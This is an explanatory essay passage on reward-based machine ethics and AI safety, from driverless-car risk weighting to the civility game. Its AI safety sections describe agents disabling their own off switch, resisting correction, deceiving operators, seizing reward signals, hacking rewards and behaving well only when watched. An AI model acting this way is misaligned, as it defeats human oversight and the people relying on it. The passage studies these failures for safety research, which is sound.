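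| Lane position | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Total risk | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 40 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Near the centre line | 20 | 25 | 25 | 70 | 10 |

The last column adds the differences between the three pairs of people. If *w* is the weight on equality, the costs are:

close: 60 + 60w

wide: 70 + 10w

With *w* at 0, the car passes close, because this does less harm overall. With *w* at 0.5, the costs are 90 and 75, so it passes wide. The choice changes at 0.2. (With three people there are three pairs, so using averages instead of sums would make no difference.)

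A designer could reach the same result by giving the cyclist's risk extra weight. If it counts double, the weighted total is 100 for passing close and 90 for passing wide. In Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, Lin suggests that putting a cyclist's safety above a driver's would not be unreasonable, since whoever introduces a new risk to society should perhaps bear it. A passenger who cared only about herself would want the car to pass close, which cuts her risk from 25 to 10.

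The car could also wait behind the cyclist. If this reduces the risks to 2 for the cyclist and 1 for each of the others, then with *w* at 0.5 the penalty for waiting is only 5, compared with 75 for passing wide. The car will then overtake only if the designer has set the penalty for the delay above 70. The value the designer places on time may therefore matter more to the cyclist than how fairly the car divides the risk of overtaking.

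Geisslinger and colleagues add a maximum acceptable risk, which a car may exceed only if it has no better option. In this example, a limit of 30 for any one person would forbid passing close, and a limit of 20 would forbid overtaking altogether.

Their algorithm is a planner and does not use RL. At each step it generates many possible paths, calculates the cost of each and follows the one with the lowest cost. It does not learn from reward, so a designer can look up why it chose a path.

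The researchers compared the ethical planner with a selfish planner, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, they looked at the 100 highest risks to each group of road users. The ethical planner greatly reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists compared with the selfish one, while the risk to the car stayed about the same. In the simulated crashes, however, the total harm to people outside the car was similar for both planners. The researchers attributed this partly to the small number of accidents.

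The other road users in these simulations did not react to the car, a serious limitation for a study of shared roads. The researchers gave all the principles equal weight and left it to society to agree on better weights. TUM (2023) described plans to test the software in traffic with a research vehicle.

### Learning to drive with a penalty for harm

An RL agent can learn from the same kind of formula if the designer turns the cost into a penalty. Li and Okhrin adapted Geisslinger and colleagues' formula in this way. They trained an agent in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenes that the driverless car company Waymo had recorded in US cities. The agent chose a target speed and a position on the road, and conventional software did the steering and braking.

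The ordinary reward was for keeping up speed, making progress and arriving. Agents lost 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, so even the standard agent had some incentive to avoid hitting people. Li and Okhrin added the risk formula in two ways. For some agents, they subtracted the resulting cost from the reward. For others, they set a limit on the total cost and increased the penalty during training whenever an agent exceeded it.

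High risks were rare, so an agent that learned equally from all its experience would have learned little about them. The researchers made their main agent return more often to experiences from which it still had a lot to learn, including dangerous ones. They also gave it a memory of recent traffic. They then tested the agents on 75 new scenes. The table shows the average risks under the strictest limit.

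| How the agent learned | Risk to others | Risk to its own car |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Own risk subtracted from reward | 0.164 | 0.040 |
| Everyone's risk subtracted from reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Limit on own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Limit on everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The agent with a limit on everyone's risk did best for both other people and itself. In one scene with heavy oncoming traffic, it stayed behind a cyclist, while the standard agent tried to squeeze past.

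Limiting only the agent's own risk achieved most of the improvement, reducing the risk to others from 0.398 to 0.099, apparently because smooth and careful driving is safer for everybody. Considering other people as well reduced it further, to 0.071, but the results varied by about 0.07 from scene to scene. The two limits also applied to different formulas, so one may have been stricter. In a simpler agent without the memory, the ethical version posed a higher risk to others than the selfish one, at 0.213 against 0.158.

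Li and Okhrin judged the agents mainly by the same formula for estimating danger that the best agents had learned to reduce. If the formula underestimates some danger, both the training and the test will miss it. The formula also used unusually good information, since its inputs were the paths that pedestrians and cyclists actually took, with some random noise added.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a study of motion planning, warns that reducing the risk to the car may increase the risk to others, and finds that the two generally differ. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) study a case where this matters, using RL to choose how a car should brake in an emergency to reduce the total harm across three vehicles. Combining RL with an earlier control method was more reliable than using RL alone. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) ranks a car's objectives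 by priority instead of adding them into a single reward.

### Learning without crashing, and learning from people

As with the robot and the vase, a car that learns safety only from collision penalties has to crash before it can learn. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to warn the car of danger before a crash. During training, one AI model compares an overhead view of the traffic with written descriptions of safe and dangerous situations. When a detector spots something important, such as a pedestrian, a larger model examines several consecutive images and assesses the danger. Both models' assessments become part of the reward. The models are too slow to control a car, so the researchers remove them after training.

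In simulation, the agent's collision severity was 1.75 km/h, versus 10.09 km/h for the best comparable method. Even without explicit penalties for collisions, it hit vulnerable road users less often than any other agent the researchers tested. This is good evidence that a reward can teach an agent caution before it crashes. It is harder to tell how such a reward divides risk between a cyclist and a passenger, because that depends on what the AI models rate as dangerous.

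In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) used people's judgments to train a car to handle dilemmas. They wrote 200 scenarios in which braking cannot prevent a crash and the car has to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two people with no training in ethical theory compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical. A model learned to predict their answers, and its predictions became the main part of the car's reward.

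The researchers then checked how often the car chose the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. It did so in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When they removed the human feedback and trained the car on a reward they had designed, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They also tried a version they called Kantian, in which staying on course was always correct. The car learned this reliably, but it could have done so without any information about the road. The researchers treated this version only as a check that the training worked.

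Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the two raters favoured self-sacrifice and inaction, and that the car faithfully learned ethics as people practise it. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the training failed. The car never swerved left, although this was the correct action in half of the 200 scenarios, and a car that always swerved left would have done slightly better overall. A preference for inaction does not explain why the car continued to swerve right. The researchers report that the learned reward had overfitted to noise in the ratings. Two raters are also too few to show how far the result reflects what people in general think.

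### Driverless taxis

Driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Huang and colleagues report that Waymo has expanded its taxi service in several US cities and that Baidu's Apollo Go has grown to 22 cities and launched services in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. Li and Okhrin's use of Waymo's recordings does not mean that Waymo trains its own cars with an ethical reward.

A good overall safety record would not show whether such a service treats people fairly. Suppose that human drivers injure 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists over a certain distance, and a driverless fleet injures 30 of each over the same distance. Total injuries fall from 100 to 60, so the fleet does less harm than human driving, as the German commission requires. But the fleet injures 50% more cyclists than the human drivers did. A regulator would need separate figures for each kind of road user to notice this.

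## Why machine ethics and AI safety turned to reward

A machine can follow moral principles without learning from reward. The Andersons' robot used a principle that a program had worked out from examples, ElliQ's developers started from a written code of ethics, and the ethical planner for cars compared the costs of different paths. Some researchers in machine ethics turned to reward because they expected written rules to fail in unforeseen situations. AI safety researchers studied reward because engineers were already training agents with it, and a very capable agent with the wrong reward could do serious damage.

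### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

In 2005, Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach described three ways to build a machine that behaves ethically. *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025) summarises them. In a top-down approach, the designer encodes moral rules before the machine starts its task. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from its surroundings which features of a situation matter morally and which decisions are good. A hybrid approach combines the two.

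Rules cannot cover every situation, but a designer who lets the machine learn has little control over what it learns. A top-down designer might give the household robot the rule "do not touch other people's things", and the robot would leave a dropped wallet on the floor instead of returning it. A bottom-up designer might show it thousands of examples of considerate housework. If all the objects in the examples were expensive, the robot might learn to be careful only with expensive things. MedEthEx, the Andersons' program for medical dilemmas, was a hybrid, because people chose the duties and the program learned how to balance them.

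According to Vishwanath and colleagues, much of the early work in machine ethics was top-down, whereas researchers who use RL mostly work bottom-up. An ethical reward combines elements of both, because the designer decides in advance which outcomes are good or bad and the agent learns which actions lead to them.

An advantage of rewards over rules is that the designer does not have to specify what the robot should do in each situation. A designer who uses rules to protect a vase may need separate ones for narrow corridors, wet floors and awkward loads. If the designer instead penalises breaking the vase, the robot can learn for itself to slow down on a wet floor. But the penalty only helps with new ways of breaking the vase, so the robot will not learn from it to avoid other harms, such as waking a baby.

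Rigley and colleagues report that some researchers consider RL the most promising approach because it lets the machine discover the best action. They object that programmers usually still have to list the morally important outcomes and choose a number for each. They cite a 2023 study that found published penalties for a car crash ranging from 10 to 1,000. In another study, experts needed four attempts on average to write a good reward function for a world of only 16 squares.

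### The complaint against written rules

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, argued that RL was general enough to describe an ideal ethical agent. They objected that earlier systems could not handle cases their designers had left out or act sensibly when it was unclear what was right.

One of these systems, by Briggs and Scheutz (2015), lets a robot refuse an instruction. The robot first checks a list of conditions, such as whether it knows how to do the task and whether the task would violate a norm. If it can prove that the task is unsafe, it refuses. Abel and colleagues point out that the robot cannot reason about a condition that is missing from its list. They make a similar complaint about systems based on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Bringsjord and colleagues, who advocated such systems,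 saw an open problem in how the robot should reason when people fail to meet their own obligations.

MedEthEx learns, but people have to supply its duties and describe each dilemma in the right form. Abel and colleagues also discuss a neural network that Marcello Guarini trained in 2006 on examples of permissible and impermissible acts. The network needed no written rules and could classify new cases, but its answers were hard to explain. It was also sensitive to the mix of examples, and could learn different ethical rules for two people if one appeared more often than the other.

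Abel and colleagues proposed an agent that starts out unsure of what is right. They assume a single true ethical utility function, which scores each outcome by how good it is. The agent cannot see this function, but it can gather evidence about it.

They model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The agent instead uses observations to update the probability of each state it might be in. A doctor who cannot see an infection can order a test, which does not cure the patient but is worth ordering if the result might change the treatment. Likewise, a question about ethics can be worth asking if the answer might change what the agent does.

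### Cake or Death

Abel and colleagues demonstrated this with a problem called "Cake or Death", taken from Armstrong (2015). An agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people cakes or to kill them, and it considers the two equally likely. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion which is ethical. Baking the cake is worth 1 if baking is ethical, and killing the three people is worth 3 if killing is ethical. The wrong action is worth 0, as is asking. The companion always answers correctly, and the agent can then act on the answer.

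The expected values of the three policies are:

bake at once: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

kill at once: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

ask first: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

The best policy is to ask which action is ethical and then do it, and this holds at other odds too. If *p* is the probability that killing is ethical, baking is worth 1 − p, killing is worth 3p and asking first is worth 1 + 2p. Asking is therefore better than both alternatives unless the agent is already certain, in which case it is worth the same as the ethical action.

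The result depends on the numbers. If asking reduced the reward by more than 0.5, the agent would kill three people without asking. It would do the same if it discounted later rewards enough. The calculation above counts them in full, but with a discount factor of 0.7, asking first is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, less than the 1.5 for killing at once. The calculation also includes no penalty for killing people when killing is wrong. With a penalty of 10, killing at once would be worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 3 = −3.5, and an agent that could not ask would bake a cake.

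Abel and colleagues write that their agent would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether they are unethical, because it avoids gathering information in ways that would lose it a lot of reward. But this is true only if the agent already thinks the experiments are likely enough to be very bad.

Armstrong had used the problem to show how moral learning can go wrong. His agent values outcomes by averaging the possible utility functions, weighted by their current probabilities. When the two functions are equally likely, baking is worth 0.5 and killing 1.5. If the agent asks, it expects to bake half the time and kill half the time, which is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1 by the current average. Killing without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent avoids asking a question whose answer might change its goal.

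Abel and colleagues prevent this by keeping the goal fixed. The agent always tries to maximise the true function, and an answer only changes its beliefs about what that function is, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant. Armstrong's agent could also treat an answer as evidence even if it knew the answer in advance, for example because it had chosen a companion who always says "death". In the POMDP, the agent expects the answer to depend on the truth, so it would learn nothing from such a companion.

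Knoks and Slavkovik like the agent's separate ethical function, but they doubt that the example shows RL producing moral behaviour. They consider it a very odd moral theory that makes killing three people the right action whenever killing scores higher under the true function. They also point out that asking first is only one of the morally optimal policies. If baking is ethical, an agent that bakes at once scores just as well. In their view, the agent asks because asking maximises expected reward, and the policy is only incidentally moral. But someone who checks before doing something that may be terrible arguably behaves better than someone who guesses and happens to be right, and the expected reward reflects this difference.

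A more serious problem is that somebody has to list the possible ethical functions. An agent that considers only cake and death cannot learn that it should do neither, whatever answer it receives. Abel and colleagues had criticised written rules for much the same gap. Their agent also does not learn by trial and error in this example, because they specify every reward and probability in advance and calculate the best policy. The example therefore shows the benefit of representing moral uncertainty, which a designer could do without training an agent on rewards.

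Their second example, "Burning Room", is closer to the work of a household robot. A person asks the robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot can take a short route through the fire, which may destroy the robot, or a longer route, which gives the object more time to burn. If the object is a can of soda, the owner would rather keep the robot, but if it is a beloved pet, the owner would want the robot to take the risk. The robot can ask which matters more, for a small penalty. Abel and colleagues conclude that it should ask whenever there is a fire. At even odds, however, the values they print make the long route better, at 5.7, than asking, at 5.6 at most. The idea is still reasonable, and asking would be the better choice if the penalty were smaller.

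These examples are small enough to solve by hand, but for POMDPs with no fixed end, no algorithm can find the best policy in every case. Even with a fixed number of steps, the calculation is usually impractical. Abel and colleagues therefore call for approximate methods that limit how far an agent can depart from the best ethical behaviour. They do not settle who should teach the agent. One person could teach it and take responsibility for what it does, or it could learn many people's preferences and try to combine them.

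### What researchers built

Vishwanath and colleagues searched seven databases for papers that mentioned RL together with a term such as "machine ethics" or "value alignment". They found 605 results published before January 2024. After they removed the irrelevant ones, 62 papers remained according to the review's introduction, or 48 according to its description of the selection process. The number of papers per year rose from 2020 and peaked in 2023.

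Changing the reward was the most common method, used in 22 entries, compared with eight for changing the policy. Thirteen entries used multi-objective RL, often with one reward for the task and another for ethics.

The counts measure how popular these methods are with researchers who use RL. They cannot show that machine ethics as a whole was abandoning logic, because the search excluded papers that did not mention RL. They also do not show that reward works better than rules, because research teams rarely used the same tests and generally compared their agents with agents that had no ethics. In two papers, for example, the researchers defined eating the ghosts in Pac-Man as unethical, and the agent learned to play without eating them. This agent should eat fewer ghosts than one that earns points for eating them, but a programmer could also write a rule that forbids eating ghosts.

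The only widely used kind of test had several agents share resources fairly. Vishwanath and colleagues warn against "anecdotal ethics", in which developers build methods around their own moral judgments. To find out whether agents trained with reward handle new cases better than agents that follow rules, researchers would need to put both in the same unfamiliar situations and compare their behavior.

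### Why a capable agent makes a wrong objective dangerous

AI safety researchers started from the objective given to a machine. Vishwanath and Slavkovik trace this concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be certain that its purpose matches ours.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, apply this to superintelligence, a system smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. They argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and that people are already using many of the resources such a system could take. People might also try to change its goal or switch it off, which would make it less likely to achieve its current goal. The system would therefore have an incentive to take resources, deceive its operators and resist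 correction, even if nobody had given it a hostile goal. It would not share people's sense of fairness unless somebody built that in.

A capable system can also find solutions that its designers would not have considered. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. This solution was harmless, but a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer might kidnap people for its experiments. Its designers would have wanted it to cure cancer without doing anything bad, but writing down everything that counts as bad is very hard.

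A system could understand its designers' intentions perfectly and still have no motivation to follow them. Similarly, evolution produced sexual pleasure because it leads to reproduction, but people who learn this do not stop using contraception.

Soares and Fallenstein propose that the system should learn values from examples and ask about whatever the examples leave unclear. If people label scenes of happy humans as good, the system may learn to value anything that looks like a happy human, and fill the world with smiling puppets. The system should notice that the examples do not distinguish people from puppets, and ask. Soares and Fallenstein call inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from people's behaviour, "a good start".

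They do not recommend ordinary RL. They warn that a reward-maximising agent may take control of the channel that delivers its reward, and that punishing it for trying would only encourage it to deceive its programmers until it could succeed. They also doubt that penalising deception would prevent it, because the agent could look for a form that the penalty does not cover.

They do not test this argument about incentives in an experiment, and it applies much better to a superintelligent system than to a robot that brings tablets. But a care robot that hides a tablet in a yoghurt exploits the same kind of gap in its reward.

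Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar case in a broader research agenda. They distinguish between verification (whether a system meets its formal requirements) and validity (whether a system that meets them behaves acceptably). For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible could keep emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. An engineer could prove that this robot meets its requirement, but the requirement should have been a clean floor.

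Russell and colleagues say that writing out our preferences may not be practical for powerful agents that act in many areas of life. They give the law as an example. Nobody can yet turn an entire body of law into a utility function, and a literal version would work badly anyway, because lawmakers rely on people to interpret the law sensibly in each case. Machine ethics has a similar complaint about written rules. But Russell and colleagues also say that RL "raises its own problems", because a sophisticated agent may try to manipulate its reward signal. They suggest research on systems that learn values while they operate, and mention IRL as one possible method.

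### Seizing the reward

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to RL in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that a sufficiently intelligent agent would change its reward signal to receive the maximum reward without doing what its designers wanted. In 2011, Daniel Dewey had raised the related problem that an RL agent's basic aim is to maximise a number, whereas people have goals in the world, such as caring for a parent, and do not pursue them to increase a score.

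Abel and colleagues reply that Bostrom's objection applies only to an agent that does not know its reward function and tries to maximise the rewards it receives. An agent that knows its reward function can use it to evaluate its plans, so it has no reason to tamper with the reward signal.

A cleaning robot that receives 10 points for a clean room might be able to rewire its reward counter to show 1,000. If the robot's goal is to receive as many points as possible, it should rewire the counter. If its goal is to maximise a known function that gives 10 to a clean room and 0 to a dirty one, rewiring the counter is worth 0, because the room would still be dirty. The robot can predict that the counter would show 1,000, but the function does not depend on the counter.

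This is a good reply, but it covers less than it may seem to. The robot needs a function that depends on the room itself and not on what its camera records, or it could cover the lens with a photograph of a clean room. Soares and Fallenstein similarly argue that designers should judge an agent by what happens in the world and not by what it observes. They add that a goal stated in human terms is hard to connect to the agent's own model of the world.

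Many RL agents also do not know their reward function. A simple Q-learning agent, for example, learns only from the rewards it receives. It cannot plan to seize its reward signal, but if it happens to seize it while exploring, it will learn to do so again. An agent that knows its reward function can still have the wrong one. Russell and colleagues' vacuum cleaner could know exactly how it earns reward and still go on dumping dirt.

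Dewey's objection concerns whether the agent's goals match ours. Abel and colleagues agree that this is an open problem but do not think it is insurmountable, and they designed their POMDP partly to address it.

### Reward hacking and side effects

Amodei and colleagues describe reward hacking as finding an easy solution that maximises the objective but goes against the spirit of what the designer intended. If a designer rewards an office robot for seeing no mess, the robot might switch off its vision, cover the mess, or hide from people so that they cannot tell it about new messes. In an extreme case, an agent seizes control of the reward signal itself.

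Amodei and colleagues distinguish this from negative side effects, which occur when an agent does its task but damages something the objective left out, as when the robot delivers the box but breaks the vase. The robot that switches off its vision fails at its task, because the office stays dirty. The researchers also discuss objectives that are impractical to check often. For example, an office robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but keep a stray phone, and it cannot ask a person about every object it finds.

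They expected these problems to grow as agents became more autonomous and worked in more complicated environments, and noted that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. They looked for changes to the objective that would make mistakes less harmful, and did not conclude that designers should give up on RL.

One idea is to penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, so that the designer does not have to list every vase. But if the robot compares the room with how it looked at the start, it will also try to stop people from changing anything. It could instead compare the room with what would have happened if it had done nothing. But then the designer has to define "doing nothing", and a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may hurt somebody.

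Another proposal is to penalise the robot for having influence over its surroundings, so that it does not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One standard measure of influence counts how many different outcomes an agent can choose between. By this measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes gives an agent very little influence, because the agent can only press it or not. The penalty could also encourage a robot to break a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

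Amodei and colleagues also suggest making the agent uncertain about its reward function and having it assume that most random changes are bad. This resembles Abel and colleagues' agent, which is uncertain about what is ethical. Amodei and colleagues mention a form of IRL in which a person and an agent work together towards the person's goals, but in 2016 they thought practical systems of this kind were still a long way off.

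### A score the agent cannot see

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) turned several of these problems into small tests. Each takes place on a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares, where an agent usually earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. The agent learns from a visible reward function, but the researchers judge it by a performance function that it never sees. When the two functions differ, the researchers call it a specification problem, because the visible reward leaves out something they care about.

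In one test, the agent has to pass through a square where it has a 50% chance of being switched off. If this happens, it stays there and loses a point per step until the episode ends after 100 steps. It can take a detour to press a button that disables the off switch. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour adds 5. The average rewards are then:

direct route: 0.5 × (50 − 10) + 0.5 × (−100) = −30

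detour to the button: 50 − 15 = 35

An agent that maximises the visible reward will press a button that disables its own off switch, although the reward has no explicit term for avoiding shutdown. The performance function counts only the episodes in which the agent is not switched off. In those episodes, the direct route scores 40 and the detour to the button scores 35, so the agent should leave the button alone.

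Another test is a version of the vase problem. The agent can push a box out of its way, and the performance function subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner, where the agent cannot get it out again. If pushing the box into the corner saves two steps, the agent gains 2 points on the reward it sees, but its performance score falls by 8.

In a third test, the agent loses points for stepping on a certain square, but only when a supervisor is present. It can tell whether the supervisor is there, so it can learn to avoid the square only when it is being watched. Similarly, if nurses penalised a care robot for nagging during the day but nobody checked on it at night, it could learn to avoid nagging only during the day.

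Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of RL agent, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden score in the specification problems. The researchers expected this, because neither agent had a way to handle a reward that left something out. The experiment therefore shows that making an agent better at collecting reward does not fix a flawed reward. It did not measure how often designers make such mistakes.

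A designer could fix any one of these grids by adding a penalty to the visible reward. Leike and colleagues wanted a method that would work in many environments without a new penalty for each, but left this as an open problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses text versions of the same grids to test language models. The prompts show the grid and the available actions but do not explain the goal, the rewards or the safety rules.

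### Where the two fields disagree

None of these four AI safety papers recommends that designers write moral values as rewards and train agents on them. Soares and Fallenstein, like Russell and colleagues, want agents to learn values, and both papers mention IRL as a possible method. Both Amodei and colleagues and Leike and colleagues assume that engineers will use RL and look for ways to make it safer. The papers are good evidence that giving an agent the right objective is important and difficult, but much weaker evidence that an ethical reward is the solution.

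Vishwanath and Slavkovik write that machine ethics researchers hope moral philosophy can help them build machines that do good, whereas some alignment research starts from the fear that AI will threaten humanity. They think neither field is closer to securing ethical behaviour. Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that the two fields fundamentally disagree, since machine ethicists would count a machine aligned with human values as a moral agent.

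Designers cannot think of everything. Abel and colleagues use this as an argument against written rules, while Amodei and colleagues use it as a warning about written rewards. A designer who forgets the vase when writing rules will probably also forget it when writing the reward.

There is still a case for using reward in a narrow job, where a designer may know which harms matter most but be unable to predict every situation in which they could occur. If the designer penalises those harms, the robot can learn to avoid them in rooms that the designer has never seen. Abel and colleagues' agent could do better still by asking its owner which objects they care about, as long as it allows for the possibility that they care about some of them.

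But leaving something out of a reward can be worse than leaving it out of a rule. A care robot that only follows written instructions for offering tablets has no incentive to hide them in yoghurt, even if the designer forgot to forbid it. Rewarding the robot for every tablet the patient swallows creates that incentive, and if hiding a tablet works once, training will make the robot more likely to try it again.

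## Writing a moral value as a reward and giving it enough weight

A designer who wants a robot to learn a moral value from reward has to write an ethical reward, then make it strong enough to compete with the reward for the robot's task. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) give a method for both steps in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that learns the best policy will behave ethically by their precise definition.

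### From a moral value to an ethical reward

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues start from moral philosophy rather than relying only on observing people, whose habits may not be ethical. Traditional theories sorted actions into obligatory, forbidden and permitted. Since the mid-twentieth century, philosophers have also discussed actions that are good but go beyond duty, such as charity. A list of duties leaves these out, so the researchers define a moral value as a pair.

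The first part is a set of norms. The second gives each action *a* a score E(a) between −1 and 1 that measures how far the action promotes the value or works against it. A forbidden action must have a negative score, and an obligatory action must have a score of zero or higher.

Civility is one example of a moral value written as a reward. An agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path while another agent walks nearby. Hitting the other agent with the garbage violates a norm and scores −1, and putting the garbage in a bin scores 1. The agent may also throw the garbage aside if this hurts nobody.

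The designer turns the pair into rewards as follows:

normative reward = −1 for each norm the agent violates, otherwise 0

evaluative reward = E(a) if this is positive, otherwise 0

ethical reward = normative reward + evaluative reward

An agent violates a norm by doing something forbidden, or by failing to do something obligatory when it could. The calculation leaves out the negative scores, so an action that is bad but permitted receives 0. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose this to avoid restricting the agent further. Every violation carries the same penalty of 1, so breaking a norm against littering would be penalised as much as breaking a norm against killing.

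They call a policy ethical if it never violates a norm and collects as much evaluative reward as any policy could, and they assume that such a policy exists. Without this assumption, the reward for good deeds can outweigh the penalty for bad ones. Suppose a robot can bin one piece of litter without bothering anyone, or three if it shoves somebody out of the way, which carries a penalty of 1. Ignoring discounting, the harmless policy earns 1 and the shoving policy earns 3 − 1 = 2. A robot that maximized only the ethical reward would shove. No policy here meets the definition of ethical, because the one with the most good deeds breaks a norm. A penalty of 3 would prevent the shoving, but the designer would have to notice the problem to set it.

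The definition also excludes norms that contradict each other, and therefore genuine moral dilemmas. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues borrow the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a true dilemma offers good reasons for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. This may be true of a single choice, but not when a machine makes the same choice in thousands of homes.

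Finally, the designer needs a model in which hitting somebody can be recognised. This is easy in the civility game, because the state records where both agents and the garbage are. The care robot with the tablets lacked comparable information, since its state did not record why the patient refused.

### The civility game

The agent now has two rewards, one for its task and one for civility. Multi-objective RL keeps such rewards separate, so each policy has a list of scores instead of a single total. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) recommends this approach when several values or groups of people conflict, with a separate objective for each value. However, it isn't always clear from the scores which policy is better, because one may do better on the task and another on civility.

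In the civility game, the agent earns 20 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for every other step, with a discount factor of 0.7. The other agent follows a fixed routine, except that half the time it stands still on the first step. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found three policies that matter, and each row of the table gives one policy's expected discounted return on the two rewards.

| Policy | Task score | Ethical score |
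|---|---|---|
| Uncivil: throw the garbage away regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 |
| Norm-abiding: never hit the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 |
| Ethical: always put the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 |

These scores fit trips of four to six steps. A four-step trip costs 1 on each of the first three steps and earns 20 on the fourth, which is worth

−1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67

An agent that throws the garbage at once and hits the other agent half the time has an ethical score of −0.5. A six-step trip is worth 0.59, and binning the garbage on the fifth step is worth 0.7⁴, or 0.24. The norm-abiding scores are what an agent would get if it threw the garbage aside the half of the time that was safe, finishing in five steps, and used the bin the other half. Because it sometimes uses the bin, an agent that only avoids breaking the norm still earns some reward for civility.

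### Finding the smallest weight that works

As in the vase example, the designer multiplies the ethical reward by the ethical weight and adds the result to the individual reward. The scores combine in the same way, so with a weight of *w* the ethical policy has a total score of 0.59 + 0.24*w*. The next table shows the totals for four weights.

| Ethical weight | Uncivil | Norm-abiding | Ethical | Best policy |
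|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 1.43 | 0.59 | Uncivil |
| 4 | 2.67 | 1.91 | 1.55 | Uncivil |
| 6 | 1.67 | 2.15 | 2.03 | Norm-abiding |
| 8 | 0.67 | 2.39 | 2.51 | Ethical |

With a weight of 4, the agent still hits people. The norm-abiding policy takes over at about 5.2. The ethical policy beats it when

0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w

which means that *w* must exceed (1.43 − 0.59) / (0.24 − 0.12) = 7.

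A larger problem has too many policies to compare one by one, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues first compute the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one positive weight. On a graph of task score against ethical score, these policies lie along the outer edge. An existing algorithm, Convex Hull Value Iteration, finds them with a version of ordinary planning that keeps every pair of scores that might be best, instead of a single best number.

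After that, only two policies matter. Each policy's total changes linearly with the weight, at a rate equal to its ethical score. As the weight grows, the policy with the highest total therefore changes from the least ethical on the hull to the most ethical, passing through each one in between. The second most ethical policy is the last to have the highest total before the most ethical one does, so the weight at which their totals are equal gives the smallest sufficient weight.

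The second policy must come from the hull. Suppose another agent avoids hitting anyone but dawdles, with scores of 0.80 and 0.13. Its policy is slightly more ethical than the norm-abiding agent's, but it is not the best at any weight. Comparing it with the ethical policy would give a threshold of (0.80 − 0.59) / (0.24 − 0.13), or about 1.9, but at a weight of 2 the uncivil policy would still be the best by a clear margin.

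The 7 measures how much reward the agent loses by arriving one step later, not how much civility matters. An agent that is one step from its destination can arrive now and earn 20. If it spends that step on the bin and arrives on the next, it earns −1 + 0.7 × 20 = 13. The civility reward has to make up the difference of 7. If the designer doubled the reward for arriving to 40, the difference would be 40 − (−1 + 28) = 13, and the agent would need nearly twice the weight to behave in the same way.

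The weight also depends on the units of the ethical reward. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used the same game with ethical rewards of 10 and −10 and found a threshold weight of 0.7.

### Training the agent

For the training run, the 2022 version needs a weight just above 7, such as 7.1. The agent learned by Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.8. It usually took the action with the highest entry in its table and occasionally tried one at random. It trained for 5,000 iterations and learned to take the garbage to the bin. Its scores settled within 1,500 episodes at those of the ethical policy, 0.59 for the task and 0.24 for ethics. (In describing this run, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues print the weight as 0.71 and the ethical score as 2.4, which belong to the 2021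 scale.)

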